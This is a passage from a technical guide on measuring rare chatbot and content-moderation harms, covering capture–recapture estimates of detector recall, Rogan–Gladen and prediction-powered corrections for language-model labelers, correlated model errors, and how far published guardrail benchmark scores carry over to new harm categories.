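Singh and colleagues also looked for misses directly. They took 336 image posts that Bluesky had labeled automatically and found the most similar unlabeled post for each in a pool of 40 million. An openly published version of Bluesky's rules flagged 47 of these. They examined the other 289 and judged 36 unsafe. They describe this as a lower bound on the recall lost by automatic labeling, but it doesn't measure recall, because they selected the posts for their similarity to known cases. The search was more useful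 for explaining the misses. Bluesky's rules act on scores from an image classifier. In 22 of the 36 misses, at least one score was fairly high but below the threshold for a label. In the other 14, none of the scores that the rules use came close, but the classifier had given the images high scores in categories for which Bluesky had no rule. A method that samples only posts scoring just below a threshold would probably find the 22 but miss the 14.

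### Comparing with a second way of finding cases

If another source also finds positives, evaluators can use the overlap between its cases and the detector's to estimate how many positives both missed. This is called capture–recapture, after a method for counting wild animals. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If 80% of the second catch have marks, they conclude that they marked about 80% of the fish in the lake.

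In the running example, the detector's flags are the first catch, and user reports could be the second. Suppose experts confirm 50 positives among conversations that users reported, and the detector had flagged 40 of them:

| | Reported by users | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 760 |
| Not flagged | 10 | unknown |

If reported cases are neither easier nor harder for the detector than other cases, estimated recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. The estimated total is 800 × 50 / 40, or 1,000 positives, which leaves 190 that neither source found. Finding 50 positives by random sampling would take about 50,000 labels.

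This method is weak because it assumes that the two sources are independent. Users are more likely to report blatant cases, which are also easier for the detector to catch. Suppose half of the 1,000 positives are blatant and half are subtle. The detector catches 490 of the blatant ones and 310 of the subtle ones, again 800 in total. Users report 45 blatant cases and 5 subtle ones, and the detector has flagged about 47 of these 50. The team would estimate recall at 94% and the number of misses at 51, when the actual number of misses is 200.

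More user reports of the same kind wouldn't correct this. They would only narrow the interval around 94%. The team could calculate separate estimates for blatant and subtle cases, but the subtle estimate would rest on only five reports. Separate estimates also wouldn't account for any type of violation that neither source ever finds, because no case of that type appears in the data.

The team can at least show how much the result depends on the assumption. Let $a$ be the number of positives that both sources found, $b$ the number that only the detector found, and $c$ the number that only users found. The number that neither found is

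$$\phi \times \frac{bc}{a}$$

Here $\phi$ is an odds ratio. It is the detector's odds of catching a reported case, divided by its odds of catching an unreported one. Independence means $\phi = 1$. With 47 cases found by both, 753 only by the detector and 3 only by users, the results are:

| $\phi$ | Positives that neither found | Total missed by the detector | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 51 | 94% |
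| 2 | 96 | 99 | 89% |
| 4 | 192 | 195 | 80% |

The true $\phi$ in this example is about 4, but no one could tell that from the three known counts. A team that reports only the first row assumes that the two sources don't tend to miss the same cases.

A second detector can replace user reports, and it will usually find more cases. But two language models with similar training and the same policy may miss the same conversations, so $\phi$ could be much higher than 4. A source that works differently is better, such as messages to the support team or reports from clinicians who hear about the chatbot from their patients. A third source lets the team check whether some pairs overlap more than independence would predict, but it still can't show how many cases all three miss.

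Dependence can also make recall look too low. If the company blocks every reply that the detector flags, users never see those replies and can't report them. All the reported cases would then be misses, and the estimated recall would be zero. The team should compare the sources on conversations where the detector ran without blocking anything. It should also exclude any reports it used to improve the detector, because the detector will probably catch those cases more often than others.

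A random sample of all traffic avoids the dependence problem, because each conversation has the same chance of selection whether or not the detector can recognize it. Singh and colleagues' 6 out of 27 is in effect a capture–recapture estimate with a random sample as the second source. A random sample can also limit the plausible values of $\phi$. If the team finds no positives among 5,000 random unflagged conversations, the detector probably missed no more than about 597, which rules out values of $\phi$ above about 12 in this example. A value of 4 remains possible, so the team still couldn't tell whether recall is 94% or 80%.

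## What happens when a language model supplies the labels?

Estimating a rare harm's prevalence or a detector's recall on it can take 100,000 labels or more, and few teams can get that many from experts. So many teams use a model labeler, a language model that applies the policy in place of a person. Dobi and colleagues report that this made labeling at Pinterest about 15 times faster and more than ten times cheaper. But when a harm is rare, even a few labeling mistakes can distort the results.

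### How small errors double the measured rate

Let $\theta$ be the true prevalence, $r$ the labeler's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. Positives make up a share $\theta$ of all conversations, and the labeler marks a share $r$ of them. Negatives make up the remaining $1-\theta$, and it wrongly marks a share $f$ of those:

$$\text{measured rate} = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Suppose a labeler with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% labels all one million conversations in the running example. It marks 900 of the 1,000 positives and 999 of the 999,000 negatives as positive. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate of 0.1%, even though the labeler classifies about 99.9% of conversations correctly.

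The false positive rate matters more than recall because it applies to the harmless conversations, which outnumber the harmful ones 999 to 1. If recall fell to 50%, the measured rate would be 0.15%, which is closer to the truth only because the extra misses offset some of the false positives. With a false positive rate of 0.01% and a recall of 90%, the two kinds of error would almost exactly cancel, but only at this prevalence. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts for the lowest false positive rate that still leaves acceptable recall.

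Labeler errors can also create false trends. If an update to the labeler raised its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise by about half, to 0.29%, with no change in the harm. Such a shift is plausible, since the false positive rates of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by 6 percentage points on Pinterest's gold labels for one policy. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary traffic, because gold sets usually contain many hard cases, but even a tenth of a point matters here. Pinterest treats sudden rises as suspect until staff have checked them.

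The distortion can be large even for fairly common categories. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to label 2,977 UK police incident logs. The model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of them, but the estimate fell to 5.0% after the researchers used human reviews to correct for the model's errors.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a team knows $r$ and $f$, it can work backward from the measured rate. The equation above is the same as

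$$\text{measured rate} = f + (r-f)\theta$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / 0.899, which is exactly 0.1%.

In practice, the team has to estimate $f$. Suppose experts check the labeler on 1,000 negatives and find no errors. This would happen 37% of the time even if $f$ were 0.1%. By the rule of three, $f$ could be as high as 0.3%, which is more than the measured rate. If $f$ is zero, the corrected prevalence is 0.21%. If $f$ is 0.19%, every positive verdict is false and the corrected prevalence is zero, and if $f$ is 0.3%, the corrected prevalence is negative. The check therefore shows only that the prevalence is between zero and about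 0.21%.

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever the measured rate is below the labeler's estimated false positive rate of 3.2%. This avoids an impossible number, but readers could mistake the zero for evidence that there is nothing to find.

Checking the labeler on more negatives helps, but experts would have to check about 118,000 to estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within 20% of its true value, even if the team already knew the labeler's recall exactly. They could get the same precision without the labeler by labeling about 96,000 random conversations themselves.

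Dobi and colleagues also find that uncertainty about $f$ dominates for rare harms, so they mostly check negatives. They draw these checks from the same probability sample as the measurement, because the labeler may make more mistakes on widely viewed posts. They normally report the uncorrected rate, and apply the correction only when $f$ exceeds about a tenth of that rate or when the labeler's bias is nearly as large as the changes they want to detect. In the running example, a tenth of the measured rate is 0.019%, and showing that $f$ is below that would take about 16,000 checked negatives with no errors.

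### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need separate estimates of $r$ and $f$. People label a random sample of the traffic that the model has also labeled, and the team subtracts the model's average error in the sample from the model's overall rate. A refined version, PPI++, adds a factor $\lambda$ that controls how much the model's labels count:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{model rate overall} - \text{model rate in sample})$$

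With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it does not use the model. The term in parentheses reduces chance error, and it adds no bias because it is zero on average for a random sample.

Suppose experts label 20,000 random conversations and find 24 positives, or 0.12%. The model marked 42 of the same conversations (0.21%), compared with 0.19% of all traffic. The sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious conversations than usual, so the estimate should come down a little. About 47% of the conversations the model marks are true positives, so each extra marked conversation should count as about 0.47 of a positive. The best $\lambda$ is therefore about 0.47, and the estimate is 0.12% − 0.47 × 0.02%, or about 0.11%.

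*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that using a model's labels reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. In the running example, $R^2$ is only 0.43 because half of the model's positive labels are wrong.

Different methods can be compared with the variance formulas that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table shows how many random human labels each method needs to estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within a fifth, if the labeler has 90% recall and can label unlimited traffic:

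| Method | $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 129,000 | 23,000 |
| PPI | 105,000 | 19,000 |
| PPI++ | 55,000 | 18,000 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are worse than ignoring the model. At 0.01%, all three methods reduce the number of labels needed by at least three quarters, and the choice between them matters much less.

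### Which correction to use

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the labeler is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels. In their simulations, when the labeler's recall and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. When they estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, the 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

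A team with a rare harm should expect much smaller differences than these. The lowest prevalence in the simulations was 10%. With 60% recall and specificity, $r - f$ is 0.2, so dividing by it multiplies every error by five. In the running example, $r - f$ is about 0.9, and the Rogan–Gladen interval would be only about 1.5 times as wide as the PPI++ interval.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. It remains valid when the human-labeled set has a different share of positives from the traffic, as long as $r$ and $f$ are the same in both. PPI does not remain valid in that case, and with a balanced set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives it would put the prevalence at about 5.1% instead of 0.1%. So Rogan–Gladen is the only one of these corrections that can use a set built from seed examples. Its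 precision is still limited. On the chatbot comparisons Lee and colleagues tested, none of seven language models was accurate enough for a corrected estimate to beat using the human labels alone.

Reusing one calibration for several datasets can give wrong prevalence estimates, because the labeler's error rates may differ between them. Suppose a chatbot update makes harmless replies easier to recognize, so the labeler's false positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The true prevalence hasn't changed, but a correction with the old rate would give an estimate of 0.044%, and the team would think it had cut the harm by more than half.

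Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors like this when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Rogan–Gladen with one calibration for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The labeler, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap, at 15 points. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with a shared calibration becomes Rogan–Gladen, so it has the same problem. Fiedler recommends calculating $r - f$ separately for each model before sharing a calibration. That requires labels for each model, so sharing saves fewer labels.

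Both corrections can fail when the random sample contains few positives. If it contains none, PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to zero and gives a prevalence of zero with a zero-width interval, just as the Wald interval does. Rogan–Gladen cannot estimate $r$ from that sample. The team can estimate $r$ from seed examples instead, if it is willing to assume that the labeler recognizes them about as often as it recognizes real cases.

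### The ordering agent: no flags and 23 defects

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. A program generated test conversations of five to nine user turns, a language model judged them, and an automatic gate decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Some involved how the chatbot handled the cart or a customer's confirmation.

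No correction can recover the true rate from this result. When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number for any $r$ and $f$. Only the human review found any defects.

The gate found nothing because it failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the language model judge's scores, so even a perfect judge would not have changed the result. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and none of these notes caused a failure. Of the 114 notes that described a problem with the cart or a confirmation, 113 were filed under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category.

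The judge's recall and false positive rate are unknown because Zhang and colleagues didn't match its notes to confirmed defects. It wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but when two people independently read a sample of 80, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). Many of the notes may therefore have been false alarms. The conversations also came from a generator that favored difficult situations, so the defect rate doesn't apply to conversations with real customers.

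A team can catch this kind of pipeline fault with little effort by sending a few seed examples through the whole system, from the conversation log to the final count. Testing the labeler alone would not reveal it.

### The catalog study: a rate below zero

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often language models recommend products, films or businesses that aren't in a given catalog. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled whether each recommended title matched a catalog entry. On a film catalog, it labeled 0.6% to 2.7% of recommendations as missing, depending on the recommender. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four rates were below zero.

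Ravikumar attributes the negative results to a shortage of labels, since only three of the hand-labeled film titles were missing from the catalog. Three titles are far too few to estimate recall. Even if the labeler gets all three right, the exact 95% interval runs from 29% to 100%. But the published error rates imply that the negative results came from the other 40 titles, which were in the catalog. The labeler wrongly called one of them missing, so its estimated false positive rate was 2.5%, higher than three of the four measured rates. The 95% interval for one error in 40 runs from about 0.1% to 13%, so the correction could have varied widely. Ravikumar sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

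The study also shows why F1 is a poor guide to choosing a labeler to estimate prevalence. A common text-matching rule had an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for the language model. But the rule overstated the share of titles in the catalog by 14 percentage points, while the language model understated it by 4. The error in a prevalence estimate depends on the difference between the numbers of false positives and misses, which F1 does not measure. A small difference can still hide many errors. The language model made 24 mistakes on 201 titles, but most of them canceled out.

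### When the detector and the labeler make the same mistakes

A labeler that is good enough for measuring prevalence may still be very misleading about a detector's performance. If the labeler is the detector itself, measured precision and recall are both 100%, regardless of their true values. Ravikumar had a milder version of this problem in an early round, when people judged titles against candidate matches supplied by one of the text-matching rules under test. They could never see a match that the rule had missed, so the rule's measured recall was exactly 100%, and Ravikumar discarded those labels.

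Two models can have the same problem if they tend to be wrong about the same conversations. In the running example, the detector flags 5,000 conversations, including 800 of the 1,000 positives. Suppose the labeler with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate labels all traffic to check the detector. In the table, "shared errors" means that the labeler misses only positives that the detector also missed, and wrongly flags only conversations that the detector also wrongly flagged.

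| | True value | Shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 80% | 95% | 38% |
| Measured precision | 16% | 36% | 14% |

If the labeler's errors are independent of the detector's, recall appears very low because the detector doesn't flag most of the 999 conversations that the labeler wrongly marks positive. If the two share errors, the detector's false alarms are counted as correct detections. The labeler's overall error rates and the measured prevalence are the same in both cases, so experts have to check the labeler separately on flagged and unflagged conversations to tell which case applies.

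Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated models weaker than itself, often more so if they came from its own company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and grader against correct answers.

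These figures don't translate directly to harm detection. When two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they always give the same answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same items. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured something closer to this, using questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. On the main set of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers from one model were worth only about 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between different models on that set was 0.59, and it wasn't clearly higher for models in the same family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two kinds of automated judge from different vendors.

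A team should avoid using the same model as detector and labeler. Asking one model for the same label several times adds little. Using a labeler from another company is a reasonable precaution, but it probably won't remove most of the shared errors. Pinterest keeps its labeler separate from the models that enforce its policies, so no model is tested against its own labels. The labeler and the enforcement models could still misclassify the same posts.

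### Which labels should experts check?

Experts can't check every label, but a few labels often account for most of the error. In the two-layer prevalence sample, each of the 2,500 labels in the high-scored layer represented 20 conversations, and each of the 2,500 in the low-scored layer represented 380. If a model supplies the labels and its false positive rate is 0.1% in both layers, it will wrongly label about 2.5 conversations positive in each. These mistakes add about 50 to the estimated number of positives in the high-scored layer and about 950 in the low-scored layer. Experts could remove nearly all of this error by checking the two or three positive labels in the low-scored layer.

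Dobi and colleagues use the same principle. When measured prevalence jumps, they rerun the labeler on the sampled posts and send experts the positives that contribute most to the estimate. They look more closely at widely viewed positives that recur for several days. Experts decide whether each positive reflects an unclear policy, a new kind of violation or a labeling mistake.

Checking only positive verdicts would introduce a bias of its own, because experts would remove false positives but never find misses. They also need to check some negative verdicts, chosen at random with known probabilities. The team can then combine everything in one estimate:

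$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{all items}} \hat y_i \;+ \sum_{\text{checked items}} \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's label for item $i$, $y_i$ is the expert's label, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that an expert checks the item. The first sum counts the model's positives. The second sum adds or subtracts the errors that experts find, each with an importance weight.

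Suppose the model labels all one million conversations and marks 1,899 as positive. If experts check all of these and one in 200 of the rest, they read about 6,900 conversations. They remove the 999 false positives, and each positive they find that the model missed adds 200 to the estimated total. The resulting estimate is typically off by about 140 positives, compared with about 380 if they had labeled 6,900 random conversations without a model. Checking only one in five of the conversations the model marked positive would require about 1,500 fewer labels and raise the typical error only to about 155, because most of the uncertainty comes from the positives the model missed.

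Checking mainly the verdicts the model is unsure about, in order to save more labels, can produce intervals that miss the true rate too often. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that do this on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for both ordinary PPI and random sampling. The initial model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the methods often failed to select these cases, which made both the estimate and its apparent uncertainty too small.

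*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes shifting toward random selection when the model's uncertainty scores are poor. But judging those scores for a new harm requires examples of harms the model confidently missed, which the team lacks. It is safer to select most of the checks on negative verdicts at random, however confident the model is.

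## How far do zero-shot scores carry over to a new category?

A team that has no budget for labels and relies on published scores may overestimate how well a detector will do on a new category. For example, a policy-reading detector with an F1 of about 80% on public test sets may score lower on encouragement of delusions. The published score is zero-shot only in the sense that the detector got no labeled examples along with the policy. It usually comes from familiar categories and fairly clear cases, and the model may have seen the test items during training.

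### What a public benchmark tests

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* shows what typically goes into a zero-shot score. The company worked with NVIDIA, which makes several of the detectors in the comparison, and used three test sets published in 2023 and 2024. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it wrote one policy covering nine kinds of harm, including violence, weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm, hate and hacking, and used it unchanged on all three sets. A general language model's training data includes a great deal about all of these, so the model could probably classify many of the items without any policy. The policy also contains six worked examples, so the test wasn't strictly zero-shot.

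One of the sets, XSTest, does include hard negatives, which are 250 harmless prompts with words that often appear in harmful ones. But the comparison scored only users' prompts, not the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show how well a detector would catch a harm that lies in the reply. Artificial Analysis itself calls for future tests to cover longer conversations and policies supplied at the time of use.

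Public test sets have another weakness, known as contamination. Anyone can download the items and their labels, so a model trained later may have learned the answers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that one detector's accuracy was 57 percentage points lower on unpublished prompts than on public ones, possibly because of contamination. A team's private conversations are unlikely to be in the training data, so any advantage the detector got from memorizing public items probably won't carry over to them.

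Scores also vary between benchmarks built for policy-reading detectors. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that the same small detector classified 89% of items correctly on one benchmark with user-defined policies and 72% on another.

### OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives F1 on two public sets, and accuracy on an internal test in which the model had to apply several policies at once:

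| Model | OpenAI's 2022 set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | Several policies, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (the model before safeguard training) | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |

The internal test counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every supplied policy, so the 46% score doesn't show that performance drops from 80% on harder material. If there are five policies and the model's errors under each are independent, about 86% accuracy per policy would produce that score (0.86<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.47). With ten policies, it would take about 93%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.

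Converting the 46.3% into accuracy per policy wouldn't make it comparable to F1, which can be very low even when accuracy is high. The tests also use different items and policies.

Comparing models within one column is safer. The four models are within about 5 points of each other on the public sets but up to 20 points apart on the internal test. Exact matching exaggerates this spread, since 32.5% and 52.2% would correspond to 80% and 88% per policy if there were five policies. Still, the public sets may separate the models poorly because a policy adds little when the harms are familiar.

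The 2022 set was also a favorable test because OpenAI created both the set and the policies it gave the models, and adapted one policy to reflect later changes. A team writing its first policy on delusions has no labels that match the policy so closely.

OpenAI concedes that detectors trained on tens of thousands of labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Its recommendation of the models for emerging harms is consistent with this, because nobody has that many labels for a new harm. But neither its report nor its announcement of the models gives a score on an emerging harm, so the recommendation is hard to check.

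*Case as Judge* gives some idea of how much labels can add. On four familiar categories (sexual, hateful, violent and shocking content), zero-shot recall was between 44% and 60%. A fixed set of examples in the prompt raised it to between 59% and 76%, and training on labels raised it to between 74% and 86%.

### What an average hides

A good average score can hide a category that the detector handles badly. A detector with an F1 of 0.85 on nine categories and 0.27 on a tenth still averages 0.79. *Poly-Guard* reports a large gap of this kind under Instagram's rules, with an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The same detector's scores can also vary widely between domains. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.62 to 0.66 on social media rules but 0.05 on violations of the EU's AI Act.

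Many of the 19 detectors in *Poly-Guard* were trained on a fixed list of harms, so a low score may mean only that a category wasn't on the list. A detector that takes the policy as input might do better. Newer versions of a detector can improve most on neglected categories. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.045 to 0.692 for misinformation, and the average over 23 categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605. The fourth version did slightly worse than the third on hate speech, though.

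Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a benchmark called GuardZoo from nine existing datasets, with 32,460 items and 15 categories of harm. They measured how well detectors tell unsafe items from safe ones, and how well they name the categories that an unsafe item violates:

| Detector | Unsafe or safe, F1 | Mean F1 over categories | Mean F1 over categories, after training |
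|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.2% | 26.6% | 70.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.6% | 40.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9% | 3.9% | 68.8% |

The first two columns of scores are zero-shot. Llama Guard correctly sorted 70% of all items into safe and unsafe, so its 3.9% category score doesn't mean that it missed nearly everything. It probably assigned many unsafe items to categories from its own list that didn't match GuardZoo's. Mo and colleagues attribute the low category scores to the difficulty of adapting to someone else's definitions without training. A team that writes its own policy also needs its detector to adapt in this way.

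Mo and colleagues report results by type of harm only after training, and they sort the harms into five groups. The trained Qwen3Guard-8B had a mean F1 ranging from 74% on social risks, such as hate speech and misinformation, to 83% on the safety of AI agents.

Even the trained detectors did worse on new sources. Mo and colleagues kept two of the nine datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's 2022 set, out of training. The trained Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 for telling unsafe items from safe ones was 36.9% on these two, compared with 91.3% on the sources used in training. Some of the drop is due to the lower prevalence of unsafe items, but the published accuracy and F1 figures imply that recall also fell, from at least 84% to at most about 35%. The 15 categories were the same throughout, so a new category could be even harder.

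GuardZoo's gold labels may favor some detectors. For 62% of the items, the label is the one that three language models agreed on. People chose the label only when the models disagreed, so a detector that shares the three models' mistakes will score too high.

### Clear cases and ordinary posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models a detailed policy based on Bluesky's rules. They tested each model on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful and 1,000 random posts. Human reviewers judged 84% of the labeled posts and 2.7% of the random posts to be unsafe.

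| Model | F1, labeled posts | Recall, labeled posts | F1, random posts | Recall, random posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.92 | 97% | 0.60 | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.92 | 97% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.92 | 96% | 0.52 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.92 | 98% | 0.41 | 58% |

An F1 of 0.92 on the labeled posts is barely better than the 0.91 a program would score by flagging every post. Lower prevalence explains part of the fall in F1 on the random posts, but it can't explain the 30-point fall in Gemini's recall. If recall had stayed at 97%, with the same number of false flags, F1 on the random posts would have been about 0.77.

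The random sample contains only 27 unsafe posts, so the 95% interval for Gemini's recall is wide, at 48% to 81%, but even its upper end is far below the 97% on the labeled posts. Gemini probably did better on the labeled posts because a classifier or a moderator had already recognized them, which makes them clearer than average. The first confirmed cases of a new harm have usually been selected in a similar way.

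Adding detailed rules to the policy's short descriptions of each category roughly halved the share of random posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The added rules didn't help a version of Llama Guard, which had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. A general model may therefore be a better choice for a new harm than a detector specialized in familiar ones.

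### Choosing the prompt on the test examples

A team can also inflate its own scores. Suppose it writes ten versions of the prompt, tries each on the same 20 labeled conversations, and reports the best result. If every version has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best score will average about 93%. About half the time, at least one version will get 19 or all 20 right. The winning prompt is no better than the others and will average 80% on new conversations.

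The inflation depends on the number of prompts and the number of examples:

| Labeled examples | Average score, one prompt | Average best score, three prompts | Average best score, ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| 100 | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 81% | 82% |

In practice the inflation will be smaller, because different prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same conversations. If all ten versions gave identical answers, there would be no inflation. Some prompts really are better than others, so choosing among them can improve the detector but also make its measured score too high.

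The same thing happens when a team reads the detector's mistakes, rewrites the policy to fix them and tests again on the same conversations. Even if the final prompt contains no examples, the team has used the labels to write it. Trying several models or reasoning settings and keeping the best also counts as selection.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers who claimed their models learned from a handful of examples had often used many more to choose the prompt. They proposed the term "true few-shot" for tests that use only the handful for everything, including choosing the prompt.

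One study tested nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 candidate prompts and five examples. One method for choosing a prompt was cross-validation, which meant predicting each example from the other four and keeping the prompt that did best. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, which could be identified only with many more labels. For the largest model, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The prompt it picked was sometimes much worse than the average one.

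Those models are long obsolete, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording. But Perez and colleagues' rule still applies that a fair comparison must count the labels used to choose a prompt as part of the data used to build the detector. Their results also suggest that a handful of examples is a poor basis for choosing between prompts, which is another reason to save scarce positives for measurement.

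### Getting a fairer estimate

The simplest remedy is to fix the policy text, model, reasoning setting and threshold before running the detector once on a locked test set. The team should log every run, because ten runs cause the same problem whether they come from one person or ten. The team can compare prompts on older categories, where labels are plentiful, and use the general format of the best one for the new policy.

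A team can also test an old category as if it were new. Someone who hasn't seen the labeled cases writes the policy, and the team finalizes the prompt before testing it once on those cases. Repeating this for several categories shows how much zero-shot recall varies. Suppose recall on six categories ranges from 58% to 93%. If the new harm is no different in kind from those six, its recall has a one in seven chance of falling below 58%, since any of the seven is equally likely to be the lowest. The actual risk is probably higher, because the model's training data contains more about old harms.

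Several studies have tested detectors on whole categories held out of training. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) removed a dataset of toxic comments from training and then treated toxicity as a new harm. Definitions in the prompt helped most when there were few examples, and made little difference once there were 16 or more. *SafeVision* (2025) tested an image detector on eight categories that its training data didn't cover, including gambling, guns and cults. With a policy and four text examples, it did about as well as general models, while other specialized detectors did much worse. But toxicity and guns are hardly new to a model that has already learned from web data, so leaving them out of the final training stage makes the test harder but doesn't show how the detector would do on an unknown harm.

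Developers can hold out definitions as well. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), also about images, reports separate results for policy definitions that were absent from the detector's training. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses 90 test categories written independently of the training categories, each with one fixed question. Violating and non-violating items in a category share that question, so a detector can't succeed just by recognizing that something is unsafe in general.

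### Do stronger models close the gap?

We have good reason to expect stronger models to do better on new categories. They encode more knowledge, which may cover a harm that is new to a company's policy. For example, a general model has been trained on text about psychosis and about how friends or relatives can reinforce a delusion. It can also reason through exceptions that a small classifier would have to learn from examples.

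Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest has about 16 separate rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions that can change whether a rule applies, and the hardest rewrites everything in terms of invented concepts, so that general knowledge is little help. A model gets credit only if it names exactly the set of rules that the conversation violates, usually five to seven of them:

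| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The larger general models were far better than gpt-oss-safeguard at handling exceptions in a full policy. Most of that gap disappeared when gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already picked out. A team can organize its own policy this way, but doing so takes more computation. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5, mainly on the hardest policies. On a score that allows some errors, it gained 14.5 points on policies with invented concepts and 5.5 on policies with exceptions, but little on policies with separate rules.

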